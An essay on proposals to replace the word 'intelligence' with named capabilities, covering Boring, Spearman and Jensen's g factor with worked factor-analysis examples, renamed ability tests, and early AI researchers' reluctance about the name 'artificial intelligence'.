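# Proposals to stop using the word "intelligence" and name specific capabilities instead

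## How a field drops a word, and why "intelligence" was proposed for removal

A writer might say, "The new AI system is more intelligent than the old one." A writer who names capabilities instead might say, "The new system repairs more of the faults in a fixed set of computer programs than the old one did, but it is no better at planning delivery routes." A capability here is something an AI system demonstrably does under stated conditions. Over the past hundred years, some psychologists, AI researchers, advocacy groups and lawyers have proposed making the second way of writing the rule and giving up "intelligence" or "artificial intelligence" in scientific, public or legal language. Philosophers use "eliminativism" about a term to mean the view that a field should drop the term rather than redefine it.

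The argument over the word "intelligence" was first about human intelligence. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists began ranking children, and later army recruits, by mental tests. They called what the tests measured "intelligence", a word people already used for something broader, and then found they could not agree on what it meant.

### Word, concept and splitting

Critics of "intelligence" have made at least three different proposals, often without separating them. The mildest is to change the word and keep the idea. The American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that psychologists would have done better with "some other and more technical term", because the everyday sense of intelligence is much broader than anything a test measures. A different term would not have changed their measurements or theories.

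Dropping a concept goes further than dropping its name. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning with phlogiston, an element that supposedly escaped from a burning object as flame. Once they understood burning as rapid oxidation, they abandoned the concept of phlogiston under any name but continued to study fire. In 1994 the psychologist Arthur Jensen, in *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence*, asked his colleagues to treat intelligence the same way. "The word and the concept alike should go completely", he wrote, and he wanted no substitute term. He meant to keep the observable fact that people differ in what they can do.

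A field can also split a concept if researchers think the old word covered several real things. Psychologists now distinguish working memory, short-term memory and long-term memory, but still use "memory" as the general term. Biologists have one species concept for groups that interbreed and another for groups that share a line of descent, and the interbreeding concept doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce asexually. Psychologists who write of "practical intelligence", "social intelligence" or plural "intelligences" are also splitting a concept. Jensen rejected all of these usages because, he argued, they only compound the confusion.

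William Ramsey's *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* gives a reason to distinguish splitting a category from eliminating it. Eliminative materialism is the view that beliefs and desires, as people ordinarily conceive of them, do not exist. Some philosophers who only want to split a category also call themselves eliminativists. Ramsey finds this ironic, because they insist that different things should not share a label but give their own view the label of a different one. Similarly, evidence that the word "intelligence" covers several abilities supports splitting the category, but it does not show that intelligence is nonexistent, as phlogiston is.

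### What the tests test

Boring's article is famous for the sentence "Intelligence is what the tests test," the standard example of an operational definition, which defines a thing by the procedure used to measure it. He based it on a set of results. When many people take a test, their scores differ widely, and they cannot change their scores much on a second attempt, however hard they try. A different test puts them in roughly the same order. Children's scores rise until about age fourteen, but children tend to keep their rank among other children as they grow. Boring wanted to state these results without first settling what intelligence is.

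Jensen later called the definition vacuous, and Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, called it "empty and circular". Lewis Terman (1921), in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, had warned two years before Boring's article against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a particular scale. Under a strict operational definition, each test defines its own intelligence, so nobody can call an intelligence test a bad one, and changing the questions changes what "intelligence" means.

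The critics are right to object to the sentence, but they aren't entirely fair to the article, because Boring offered the definition only as a starting point, until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He proposed to extend it by correlating people's scores on an intelligence test with their performance on some other measured task. If the correlation was 60 percent, Boring thought it roughly right to regard the task as 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent some special ability. (A statistician today would square the correlation and put the shared variation at 36 percent.) Researchers can use this procedure to find out how far the thing they measure reaches beyond the test.

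That way of working is close to what psychologists now call construct validation. A construct is a property, such as anxiety or verbal ability, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Some of the evidence for it has to come from outside the test. For instance, a theory of anxiety implies that scores on an anxiety scale should rise before an operation and should have little to do with vocabulary, and researchers can check both. If intelligence is a construct, it makes sense to ask whether a test really measures it, and the answer may be no. The same question now comes up about the benchmarks developers use to compare AI systems.

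Edward Thorndike had already made a similar argument in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* in 1921. He wrote that a score's value lies in how well it predicts a person's performance on other intellectual tasks. In his example, a twelve-year-old boy's scores on several of the leading tests would predict rather accurately how he would cope with book-learning. They would predict less accurately how he would think about a machine he tended or crops he grew, and perhaps less accurately still how he would think about other people and their passions. So the name "intelligence" implied more than the evidence supported, and Thorndike admitted that some psychologists, apparently including himself, had claimed a generality for their measures that would be hard to justify.

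Boring described how the testers' vocabulary misled the public. They had called a person's tested intelligence a "mental age" and its increase in childhood "mental growth". When the US Army's wartime testing put the average adult's mental age at about fourteen, people concluded that they belonged to a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring pointed out that skill and knowledge presumably keep accumulating throughout adult life, and that the army had competent surgeons who scored low on the tests. "It is high time for a change of words here", he wrote, referring to "mental", which his colleagues had let stand for "intelligent". He thought the damage was already done with "intelligence" itself.

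### Two symposia on one question

Thorndike and Terman were writing for a 1921 symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, which published the views of fourteen leading investigators on what intelligence is and how to measure it. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked a new group of experts, twenty-four by EBSCO's count, what intelligence is. People who want to drop the word, including Jensen, have treated the two symposia as proof that the question has no answer.

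The 1921 replies illustrate the disagreement. Thorndike defined intellect as the ability to respond well to a situation, judged by truth or fact, and warned that separating it sharply from interest, persistence or knowledge was probably unwise. Terman took up an older definition by the German psychologist William Stern, general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life, and repeated the objection that it does not specify which adaptations are worth more than others. He placed the important differences between people above perception and simple memory, in abilities such as extracting meanings.

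Sixty-five years later, in 1986, the editors conceded that psychologists still could not quite agree on what intelligence is and seemed far from understanding it. The two sets of answers did overlap, though. Sternberg and Kaufman report that the ability to learn and adapt to one's surroundings was prominent in both, and that the main addition in 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. In 1994 fifty-two researchers went further and signed a common description of general intelligence.

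The disagreement over how to define "intelligence" does not prove much by itself. Philosophers have found almost no everyday or scientific word that can be defined without counterexamples. "Unmarried man" looks like a safe definition of "bachelor", but it also covers the Pope, whom few people would call a bachelor. If the lack of an agreed definition were enough to condemn a word, "species" and "health" would have to go too, along with most of the words needed to describe specific capabilities in place of "intelligence".

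Disagreement about a word is more serious when people act on different meanings without noticing. Sternberg and Kaufman describe a study in San Jose, California, in which Latino parents tended to stress social competence when describing an intelligent child, while Asian parents, Anglo parents and teachers gave more weight to cognitive skills. The more closely a group's parents shared the teachers' conception, the better its children did, without exception. This perfect match is less striking with only a handful of groups, and it cannot establish the cause. The study does suggest that a teacher and a parent who both call a child bright may be praising different qualities.

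### One name for two things, two names for one

A vocabulary like this invites two mistakes, which psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. For example, someone might treat a verbal test score and a knack for handling people as amounts of one quantity because both are called "intelligence". The jangle fallacy, which the American psychologist Truman Kelley named in 1927, is to assume that two things must be different because they have different names. Kelley was thinking of intelligence tests and school achievement tests. Schools bought both and treated the two results as separate facts about a child, although the tests largely measured the same thing.

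Replacing "intelligence" with a list of abilities protects against the jingle fallacy, which is treating different things as the same because they share a name. But it makes the jangle fallacy easier to commit, because separate names can make one ability look like several. Only data can settle how many distinct abilities there are. The data Thorndike summarized in 1921 support neither a single ability nor a set of unrelated ones. The correlations between different intellectual tasks never reached 1.00, and he expected that they would still fall short if everyone had had identical training. Yet the various "intelligences", as he called them, were related closely enough that a measure of any one was usually a better guide to the others than a teacher's opinion.

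### When a word should go

Philosophers of science call what happened to "species" and "memory" conceptual fragmentation, and they count "intelligence" as a classic case. A field adopts a word when it knows only a few of the phenomena. Researchers then find others that are related but not quite the same, and stretch the word to cover them. Each new definition serves a use, several of the uses prove worth keeping, and eventually no definition has a better claim to the word than the rest. Fragmentation alone does not require a field to drop the word, but the case for dropping it is stronger when people use the word for many different theoretical purposes and when their conclusions depend heavily on what it means.

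Both conditions concern a particular debate, so whether a word should be dropped can depend on the setting. In materials science, "hard" can refer to how well a substance resists scratching, denting or breaking. An engineer choosing a material is better off naming the property, but can still talk about hard and soft metals in casual conversation. In a 1942 book on the measurement of hardness, the author considered whether science should eliminate the word and concluded that it should not.

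Experience suggests that defining a word carefully instead of dropping it works less well than one would expect. Readers bring their own meaning to a familiar word whatever definition the author gives, and few words are more familiar than "intelligence". In 2005 the philosopher Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics is an inconsistent theory, and he explained what he meant by "theory". Critics replied that the theory is consistent. The two sides held almost the same view of its content, but they reached opposite conclusions because they used the name slightly differently.

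In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers offers a procedure, the method of elimination, for finding out whether a given argument has this defect. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If they find one, the dispute was substantive, and they can argue about the new sentence directly. If they find none, the dispute was about language. As a working rule, Chalmers counts the new disagreement as part of the original if agreeing that the new sentence is true would lead reasonable parties to agree that the old one is true, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to agree that the old one is false.

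Suppose two engineers disagree over whether a chess program is intelligent, and are then barred from using that word or near-synonyms such as "smart". They may find that one of them expects the program to learn a different board game without new code and the other does not. That is a real disagreement, and an experiment would settle it. Or they may agree about everything the program can do, how it does it and what it could learn, in which case they disagree only about how to use the word. Chalmers insists that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the two people having it, not on the sentence they dispute, so two other engineers might have a substantive dispute in the same words.

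He has a variant for questions of the form "What is X?", called the subscript gambit. For example, intelligence₁ could stand for the ability to learn new tasks, and intelligence₂ for a high average score on a fixed set of tests. The parties then ask what they still disagree about. They may well disagree about something, such as whether systems that gain in intelligence₂ also gain in intelligence₁.

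The method can mislead when a language has no other words for what is in dispute. If "good" were the only moral term in English, barring it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but the disagreements would remain. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare and involve only especially primitive concepts. "Intelligence" does not seem to be such a concept, since the contributors to both symposia readily described it in terms of learning, adapting and reasoning.

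Those who want fields to drop words more often argue that removing one unnecessarily does little harm, because writers need a few longer phrases at most. That is true of "hard" in a parts specification. It is less clearly true of a word that people also use to claim that several things go together, because a list of those things omits the claim unless someone states it explicitly. Defenders of fragmented terms therefore keep the general word alongside the precise ones wherever it helps the field do something that the precise ones alone do not. For "intelligence", they would have to show that the general word supports predictions or explanations that a list of specific capabilities does not.

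All of this assumes that the people arguing care about the subject matter and not the word. But as Chalmers says, sometimes the word itself matters. Whether an act counts as "murder" under a statute determines what happens to the accused, and whether a community calls something "torture" changes how people respond to it. When a word is used in a law or a public campaign, one therefore has to ask whom it covers and what it leads people to do, as well as whether the disagreement would remain without it.

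## Spearman, Jensen and the proposal to speak of abilities and g

In the 1920s American psychologists had reason to feel confident about mental tests. The army had tested nearly two million men, schools and universities were testing their pupils, and enthusiasts expected the scores to guide everyone to a suitable education and job. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist who had studied the correlations between people's test scores for more than twenty years, thought the testers were relying on the word "intelligence" when it had no settled meaning. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) set aside the question of what intelligence is, which the 1921 symposium had failed to settle, and asked the simpler question of which mental activities the testers meant the word to cover.

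### Which abilities the word covered

Spearman concluded that "intelligence" had become "a mere vocal sound" because psychologists disagreed so widely about what it included. Only half of the authorities counted memory as part of it. The US Army's tests left out memorizing, while the scale of the French psychologist Alfred Binet included it. Some testers contradicted themselves. Terman tested memory in individual examinations but not in group ones, and Binet kept it in his scale although he thought that memory only simulates intelligence. William Stern excluded imagination from intelligence, but the American psychologist Robert Yerkes devoted six of the twenty parts of his scale to imagination. Some writers welcomed the tests' heavy use of language because they considered language the clearest sign of human intelligence, while others complained that it distorted the results. Some psychologists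 held that attention was the whole of intelligence, others that it was a part, and others that it was no part at all. A few included sensation, although "intellect" had for centuries meant a power distinct from the senses.

He repeated a story from Trabue, a psychologist who had constructed mental tests. A woman with a very bad test record had become housekeeper at one of the finest hotels on Fifth Avenue, where she directed about fifty maids, three carpenters, two decorators and a plumber. Trabue insisted that she was intelligent despite her test results. Because nobody had settled what "intelligence" meant, nobody could tell whether the test had failed or Trabue meant something it was never designed to measure.

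Terman had defended the testers by comparing intelligence with electricity. Physicists had measured electricity accurately while holding mistaken ideas about its nature, he argued, so psychologists could measure intelligence before they could define it. Spearman agreed that a physicist can do without knowing the inner nature of electricity, but replied that the physicist must know where to look for its effects. If several galvanometers, which register current, stand on a bench and nobody has settled which one is in the circuit, the physicist cannot take a measurement. Psychologists who had not decided whether memory or attention belonged to intelligence were in the same position, in Spearman's view, because they had to know "if not what, at any rate which, it is".

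Terman might have answered that scores on different mental tests agree, and that physicists learned which instruments to trust partly by finding that their readings agreed. This answer has some merit, and Spearman's research relied on the same kind of evidence. But agreement between scores only justifies measuring whatever the tests have in common, not calling it by the broader name "intelligence".

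Other testers said that the tests worked, since the scores matched teachers' opinions of their pupils. Spearman answered that the test-makers had chosen the tests to match those opinions, and that pupils might do well at school for a reason as trivial as being keen to show off.

A definition would not have solved the problem either. The most popular one was still adaptability to new situations. To the philosopher Herbert Spencer, adaptation meant furthering the life of the race, and to Stern it meant fulfilling a purpose. Stern counted any task as a situation, including a test, while the psychologist Stanley Porteus objected that the tests of the day did not require dealing with new situations. Spearman remarked that psychologists could all accept the formula as long as each interpreted it differently. He thought the medieval definition of intelligence as abstract thinking had the best claim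 to the word. But medieval philosophers had divided abstract thinking into forming concepts, judging and reasoning, and a person might do one of these well and another badly. The testers were giving each child a single score, but grouping several abilities under one clear definition does not make them a single quantity.

Spearman also did not think that a list of abilities was automatically better. A railway system, reportedly the largest employer in the world, had for four years tested all its job applicants for nine separate powers, including "observation", "concentration", "reckoning" and "quick grasp". It used one test for each and gave no score for intelligence. This was an early attempt to name specific capabilities instead, but "observation" may be as loose a word as "intelligence". Spearman considered correlation the vital evidence. If people who do well on one test of observation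 do no better than others on a second such test, the railway has no reason to expect the first test to pick out workers who will notice a faulty signal.

Spearman therefore started from the correlations between test scores. He divided each score into a part that reflects something common to all the tests and a part specific to that test. He called the common part g, a letter with no earlier meaning.

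### Jensen's two proposals

Arthur Jensen took up Spearman's complaint sixty years later. In *Psychometric g as a Focus of Concerted Research Effort*, a 1987 editorial for the journal *Intelligence*, he wrote that "intelligence" had been tried and had apparently failed. In his 1994 chapter comparing intelligence with phlogiston, he asked psychologists to drop both the word and the concept from all scientific work.

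Jensen's *The g Factor* (1998) makes a narrower proposal, to drop the word "intelligence" only when describing differences between individual people. It keeps the word for comparisons between species, where it refers to all the processes in a nervous system that let an animal adapt to its surroundings, such as perceiving, learning, remembering and solving problems. In this sense, dogs and humans differ in intelligence, but all biologically normal humans have the same intelligence.

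The distinction is not clear-cut, because Jensen also thought that people's brains process information at different speeds. "The same intelligence" must then mean the same kinds of process, even if they run better in some people than in others. The distinction is still a retreat from the 1994 position, because it treats intelligence as a useful concept for comparing a human with a dog, whereas chemists stopped using phlogiston altogether.

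In *The g Factor*, as in the 1994 chapter, Jensen declined to offer any substitute for "intelligence", though people often say he replaced it with g. He instead offered a chain of definitions that starts from a single observable act and ends with g.

### From a single act to g

The chain begins with an item performance, which is any voluntary act that other people can observe or record, such as answering "four" to "what is two plus two?", parking a car or hitting middle C on a piano. Reflexes and fainting don't count because they are involuntary.

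Performance on a test item counts as an ability if the person can repeat it more reliably than chance would allow, if observers can score it against an objective standard, and if it has some generality. *The g Factor* illustrates generality with a person who hears seven digits and repeats them correctly. The digits might happen to be the person's own telephone number, so the examiner might require success on three out of four trials with different digits to establish an ability.

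To count as mental, an ability must also be independent of any particular sense or muscle. For example, a blind person can understand a question by hearing it, and a deaf person by reading it. Among people without a serious sensory or motor handicap, differences in the ability should also have little to do with eyesight, strength or dexterity.

A test is a collection of items that call for such abilities, and the score is usually the number of items a person gets right. Jensen is already going beyond direct observation when he uses the score, since an observer can see a child repeat seven digits but has to count correct answers to get a total of 43.

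A factor is a hypothetical variable that researchers infer from the correlations between tests. They use factor analysis, a family of mathematical methods for describing many correlations with a few underlying dimensions. In Jensen's imaginary example, researchers start with 243 test items and group those that correlate most strongly into 27 tests. The tests form nine clusters, the first-order factors, which might correspond to such things as verbal or numerical ability. These nine factors also correlate and yield three broader ones. The most general factor, g, is what these three have in common.

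The last step depends on what psychologists call the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to do better at arranging blocks into patterns and at repeating digits backwards. Jensen reported that he had never found a genuine exception in a large, representative sample of the population.

### Working back from correlations to a factor

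A small example with made-up numbers shows how researchers recover a factor they cannot observe. Suppose a vocabulary test, an analogies test and a sentence-completion test share one factor and nothing else. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the three loadings are .8, .7 and .6. Because only the factor connects the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings:

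- vocabulary and analogies: .8 × .7 = .56
- vocabulary and sentence completion: .8 × .6 = .48
- analogies and sentence completion: .7 × .6 = .42

A researcher has only the three correlations and must work backwards. Multiplying the two that involve vocabulary gives .8 × .8 × .7 × .6. Dividing by the remaining correlation removes the .7 and the .6, and the square root of what is left is vocabulary's loading:

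√(.56 × .48 / .42) = √.64 = .8

The .64 means that 64 percent of the variation in vocabulary scores is associated with the factor. The other 36 percent is specific to the vocabulary test or comes from measurement error.

With three tests, the three correlations are just enough to fix the three loadings, so a fourth test is needed to check whether one factor was the right assumption. If its loading is .5, it correlates .40 with vocabulary, .35 with analogies and .30 with sentence completion. The researcher can split the four tests into two pairs in three ways and, for each split, multiply the correlations within the pairs. The products are .56 × .30, .48 × .35 and .42 × .40, which all equal .168. If the three products differ by more than chance would explain, one common factor is not enough. Spearman used the differences between such products, which he called tetrad differences, to test for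 g.

The factor in this example may be narrower than g. In *The g Factor*, the loadings .8, .7 and .6 are on one of the narrower first-order factors, which correlates .9 with g, so a test that loads .8 on the narrow factor loads .8 × .9 = .72 on g. Three verbal tests can share a verbal factor as well as g, and researchers need a variety of tests to distinguish the two.

### Reliable scores from weakly related items

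Single test items correlate only weakly with one another. Jensen writes that mental test items picked at random from a large and diverse pool have an average correlation of about .10, and that even in tests built to be as uniform as possible the average seldom exceeds .20. A long test can still produce a dependable score because it contains so many pairs of items. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, and what the items share accumulates in the total while lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out.

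The Spearman-Brown formula gives the resulting reliability, which is the proportion of the variation in scores that does not come from measurement error. For n items with an average correlation of r, it is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). A hundred items with an average correlation of .20 give

(100 × .20) / (1 + 99 × .20) = 20 / 20.8 = .96

Jensen's chapter gives the figure for this case as .99, which is too high. A test would need about four hundred such items to reach .99.

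A test can be highly reliable and still measure more than one thing. Suppose a test has fifty vocabulary items and fifty items on balancing on one foot. Items within each half correlate .40 with each other, and the two halves are unrelated. The average correlation over all pairs is still about .20, so the formula again gives .96. The total score would be reliable even though it combined two unrelated abilities. This is why Jensen's chain continues from the test score to factors.

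Some evidence counts against critics' suspicion that factor analysis creates g instead of finding it. The same methods yield several broad factors and no general one when applied to personality questionnaires, so they do not inevitably produce a general factor. Researchers at an American air force base analysed the scores of 9,173 recruits on ten tests by fourteen methods, and the resulting g scores correlated .984 on average. The choice of tests matters more than the choice of method. Edward Thorndike's son Robert sorted 48 air force tests into six batteries at random and inserted 17 further tests into each battery, one at a time. The g loadings of those 17 tests correlated .85 on average between batteries, so the batteries give similar but slightly different versions of g.

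Jensen says that his definition of a mental ability leaves open whether mental abilities correlate with each other, so the positive manifold is a discovery and not a consequence of the definition. This is largely true, but this step in his argument is weaker than he presents it. *The g Factor* excludes an ability that correlates with something like eyesight or strength from the mental abilities if its largest loading falls on a physical factor. That rule would exclude a skill that correlated with sharp hearing and little else, and so remove a possible exception to the positive manifold.

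### A factor needs more than one person

The g factor describes how people differ, so it is not a property of a single mind considered alone. If everyone in a population had exactly the same abilities, their scores on each test would differ only by chance error, no test would correlate with any other, and factor analysis would find no g, even though everyone could still reason, learn and remember.

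Jensen agrees and illustrates the point with dart players. An observer who watches one player improve over fifty throws sees a process, in this case learning. If the observer compares two players and finds that one learns faster at darts and at many other tasks, the consistent difference is evidence of a factor. Nobody could discover the factor by watching one player. The factor's size also depends on the group. Selective universities admit students largely by criteria that reflect g, so their students differ less in g than the general population does, and g explains less of the variation in their scores.

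Because g describes how people differ from one another, the new vocabulary cannot replace every use of "intelligence". A psychologist can report that a patient's g is higher than that of most adults, but she cannot explain how he solved a particular problem by saying that he used his g. People also use "intelligence" for what a single mind does when it works something out. The sense of the word that Jensen kept for comparing species is closer to this use than g is.

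Even for comparing people, g leaves much out. In the Wechsler scales for children and adults, a widely used family of intelligence tests, g accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in scores on the separate parts. Three narrower factors together account for about 16 percent, and about 40 percent is specific to the individual parts. Most of the remainder is measurement error. "Abilities and g" therefore describes Jensen's proposal better than "g" alone.

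Jensen hoped to connect g, which describes differences between people, with something inside each person. In his 1994 chapter he proposed that g rests on three properties of the brain: how fast nerve impulses travel, how quickly nerve cells alternate between being ready and not ready to fire, and how long traces of new information last. A person with fast impulses can do more with a piece of information before losing it. One of his main pieces of evidence was a study of 147 male university students. Researchers estimated how fast impulses travelled from each student's eye to the visual part of his brain, and found that two versions of the estimate correlated .18 and .26 with scores on an untimed reasoning test. Jensen suggested that conduction speed might account for as much as a quarter of the variation in g in the general population. The larger of the two raw correlations corresponds to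 about 7 percent of the variation in scores. He reached the higher figure by adjusting for the narrow range of ability among students and for measurement error, though the researchers had not calculated the adjustment for error. He said the result needed ample replication.

### Other explanations of the same correlations

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, argued that a common factor in the scores does not require a common cause in the mind. His alternative works with the numbers from the earlier example. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small elements, which Thomson called bonds, and their strengths vary independently from person to person. A test score is the sum of the bonds that the test draws on. The vocabulary test draws on 640 of them at random, the analogies test on 490 and the sentence-completion test on 360. Vocabulary and analogies will then have about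 314 bonds in common, and their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

314 / √(640 × 490) = 314 / 560 = .56

The other two pairs correlate at .48 and .42. These are the same correlations that a single factor produced, but here no single ability causes them.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, argues that Thomson only restated Spearman's theory, because if any bond can help with any test, each bond is a small piece of general ability, and the proportion of bonds a test uses is its g loading in another form. In the example, the proportions .64, .49 and .36 are the squares of the loadings. Tredoux also objects that Thomson never explained how a mind would call up the right proportion of bonds for each problem. Thomson did not claim to have described how the brain works, so this objection counts against treating his model as a theory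 of the mind, as some later psychologists have wanted to do.

The rest of Tredoux's argument supports Thomson's position more than it weakens it. If the two models predict the same correlations, the correlations cannot show that people differ in one underlying thing. It is also hard to justify calling a bond a piece of general ability when any given test may not use it. Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who had studied under Spearman, recalled feeling "something near panic" when Thomson showed that random factors could account for Spearman's results.

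Psychologists have since offered other explanations. In 2006, the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities may begin as separate and then help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more of what a teacher explains and so gets better at arithmetic, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of more new words. After years of this, the abilities correlate even though they had no common source. In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which holds that each test draws on several mental processes. Some are specific to words or shapes, and others, such as holding a goal in mind, are needed for many kinds of task. In their theory, tests correlate because the sets of processes they use overlap, although no single process is common to all tests.

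All of these theorists accept the positive manifold and can use g as the name of a statistical summary. They disagree about whether the summary corresponds to anything in a person's head. Jensen's definitions are compatible with either view because they separate the factor from its cause. The change of vocabulary helps here because researchers can investigate whether people differ in one property of the brain or in many that overlap, which is a clearer question than whether general intelligence exists.

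### Does the phlogiston comparison fit?

Chemists abandoned phlogiston because oxidation explained burning without it, not because they had failed to define the term. Some materials gained weight when they burned, although they were supposed to be losing phlogiston, and its defenders had to suggest that it had negative weight. Oxidation explained the gain, because a burning substance takes up oxygen from the air.

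Jensen's chapter does not replace intelligence the way chemists replaced phlogiston with oxygen. If his theory of the brain turned out to be right, it would explain why people's scores on different tests correlate, and many psychologists would say it had explained intelligence. The old and new concepts are also closer than they were in chemistry. According to *The g Factor*, total scores on the Wechsler tests, the familiar IQ, correlate more than .95 with scores on the g factor, whereas no measure of phlogiston survived as a good measure of oxygen. The history of "weight" in physics is a closer parallel. Physicists separated the amount of matter in a body from the pull of gravity on it, found that the two are closely related at the earth's surface, and kept using the old word where the difference did not matter.

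Jensen also compared "intelligence" to animal magnetism, a force that supposedly flowed from the hypnotist's mind to the subject's. Anton Mesmer used it to explain hypnotic trances in the eighteenth century. Investigators, including Benjamin Franklin, found no sign of the force apart from the trances, and "animal magnetism" became another name for hypnosis. Similarly, saying that a girl solves puzzles because she is intelligent explains nothing if the only evidence of her intelligence is that she solves puzzles. Saying that she does well on most tests because she has a high g explains nothing either, unless g has a cause that researchers can identify without looking at the test scores. This is one reason Jensen wanted evidence from nerves and reaction times.

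### Whether g is the old concept under a new name

Since IQ and g scores agree so closely, a sceptic may say that Jensen dropped the word "intelligence" but kept the concept. Jensen himself described IQ as a slightly diluted stand-in for g. Even researchers who defend g often treat "g" and "intelligence" as equivalent. Tredoux, for example, calls Spearman's g a "general factor of intelligence".

g still differs from "intelligence" in two ways. First, other researchers can repeat the factor analysis with different tests and see whether the result holds, as Robert Thorndike did, but nobody can do the same for "intelligence" until they know what the word covers. Second, g excludes much that the everyday word includes. A psychologist who says that the hotel housekeeper had a low g is making a claim about her performance on a wide range of mental tests, and Trabue could accept that claim and still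 admire her management.

The new term has not ended the arguments about what researchers are measuring. *More than Just 1 g*, an article whose subtitle refers to "the general intelligence paradox", describes a conflict in the evidence. When researchers compare broad factors, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems seems to match g almost perfectly. When they compare the separate parts of tests, the parts that depend more on learning and culture tend to have the higher g loadings. The first result suggests that g is mainly reasoning ability, and the second that it depends considerably on acquired knowledge. Spearman had a similar difficulty, and said that he could identify g by its site, meaning the tests in which it appears, but not by its nature. However, testers in 1927 could not agree on which tests to look at, and g researchers now largely can.

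Jensen's claims about race affected how people received his proposal. In 1969 he argued that genetic differences probably explained part of the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans, and he pursued the argument in a 1973 book. The evidence has never established this claim. The 1969 article caused protests, and many readers saw his later work on g as part of the same campaign. His change of vocabulary could not reassure them, because people could still claim that groups differ in g. *The g Factor* reports that the factor is almost identical in the test scores of Black and white American children. That result describes how scores on different tests correlate within each group, and it does not explain why the groups' averages differ.

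The question of what the tests measure also reached the courts. In the *Larry P.* case, a federal court restricted the use of IQ tests with Black children in California's public schools. A witness for the plaintiffs had testified that the tests measure a person's experience with particular information and habits. In a commentary, Jensen (1994) called that view utterly false. Some evidence supports his objection, because vocabulary tests have high g loadings even when the other tests involve no words. But his explanation, that people with a higher g learn more words from the same exposure, applies to people who have had similar opportunities to learn. The two sides in such cases disagreed partly about whether the children had had similar opportunities.

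### What psychologists did with the word

Psychologists as a profession did not follow Jensen. *Intelligence*, the journal that printed his 1987 editorial, kept its name. Researchers founded the International Society for Intelligence Research in 2000, and a new journal called *Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities* appeared in 2025, combining the word he wanted to drop with the kind of phrase he preferred. Personnel psychologists, who study hiring and job performance, often write "general mental ability" instead, but they usually mean much the same thing as others mean by "general intelligence".

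Some test publishers also chose other names, but only one of three often-mentioned cases dropped the word "intelligence" from an existing title. The Lorge-Thorndike Intelligence Tests became the Cognitive Abilities Test at the end of the 1960s. The Otis-Lennon Mental Ability Test of 1967 already lacked the word, and its 1979 successor, the Otis-Lennon School Ability Test, replaced "mental" with "school". The psychologist Colin Elliott developed the Differential Ability Scales of 1990 from his British Ability Scales, whose title also lacked the word.

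The renamed tests also changed in other ways, some more than others. The Cognitive Abilities Test added a quantitative reasoning section to its verbal and nonverbal ones, so schools received a separate quantitative score, which the older test had not reported. Its publisher replaced the IQ with a "standard age score" but kept the average at 100 and the same spread, so teachers could read the new number as they had read the old one. The Otis-Lennon test replaced its IQ with a "school ability index" on the same scale. The new name refers only to ability at school, which fits Edward Thorndike's view that such scores are best at predicting book-learning.

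The Differential Ability Scales depart furthest from the older practice. They emphasize separate scores for separate abilities, and their overall score, General Conceptual Ability, uses only the subtests with high g loadings instead of all of them. This is close to what Jensen recommended. But the overall score has an average of 100 and the same spread as a Wechsler IQ, and psychologists use it for many of the same purposes.

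A test's name has no effect on how it correlates with other tests. The General Aptitude Test Battery, which American employment services used for job applicants, has neither "intelligence" nor "IQ" in its name, but its general score correlates .76 on average with various IQ tests, according to *The g Factor*. Jensen estimated its loading on g at .87, about the same as that of the IQ tests. An employer who assumed that this score and an IQ score measured different things because their names differ would be committing the jangle fallacy.

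## AI researchers who avoided the name "artificial intelligence", 1973 to 2007

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer project on "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence that was described precisely enough. Their topics ranged from language to "neuron nets", simple models of nerve cells, so the name covered very different methods from the start.

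According to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, McCarthy said he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with "cybernetics", the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He thought its emphasis on feedback was misguided, and he did not want to defer to its founder, Norbert Wiener, or have to argue with him.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought a working theorem-proving program to the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes" to "artificial intelligence". In a passage that a website reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Simon later explained that "simulation" could suggest a fake, because dictionaries also define "simulate" as taking on the appearance of a thing without the reality. "Complex information processing" is too broad, since it could also describe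 running a large company's payroll. Simon concluded that, with "artificial intelligence", it might be easier to "cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

### Lighthill's three subjects

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. The council published his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), in 1973.

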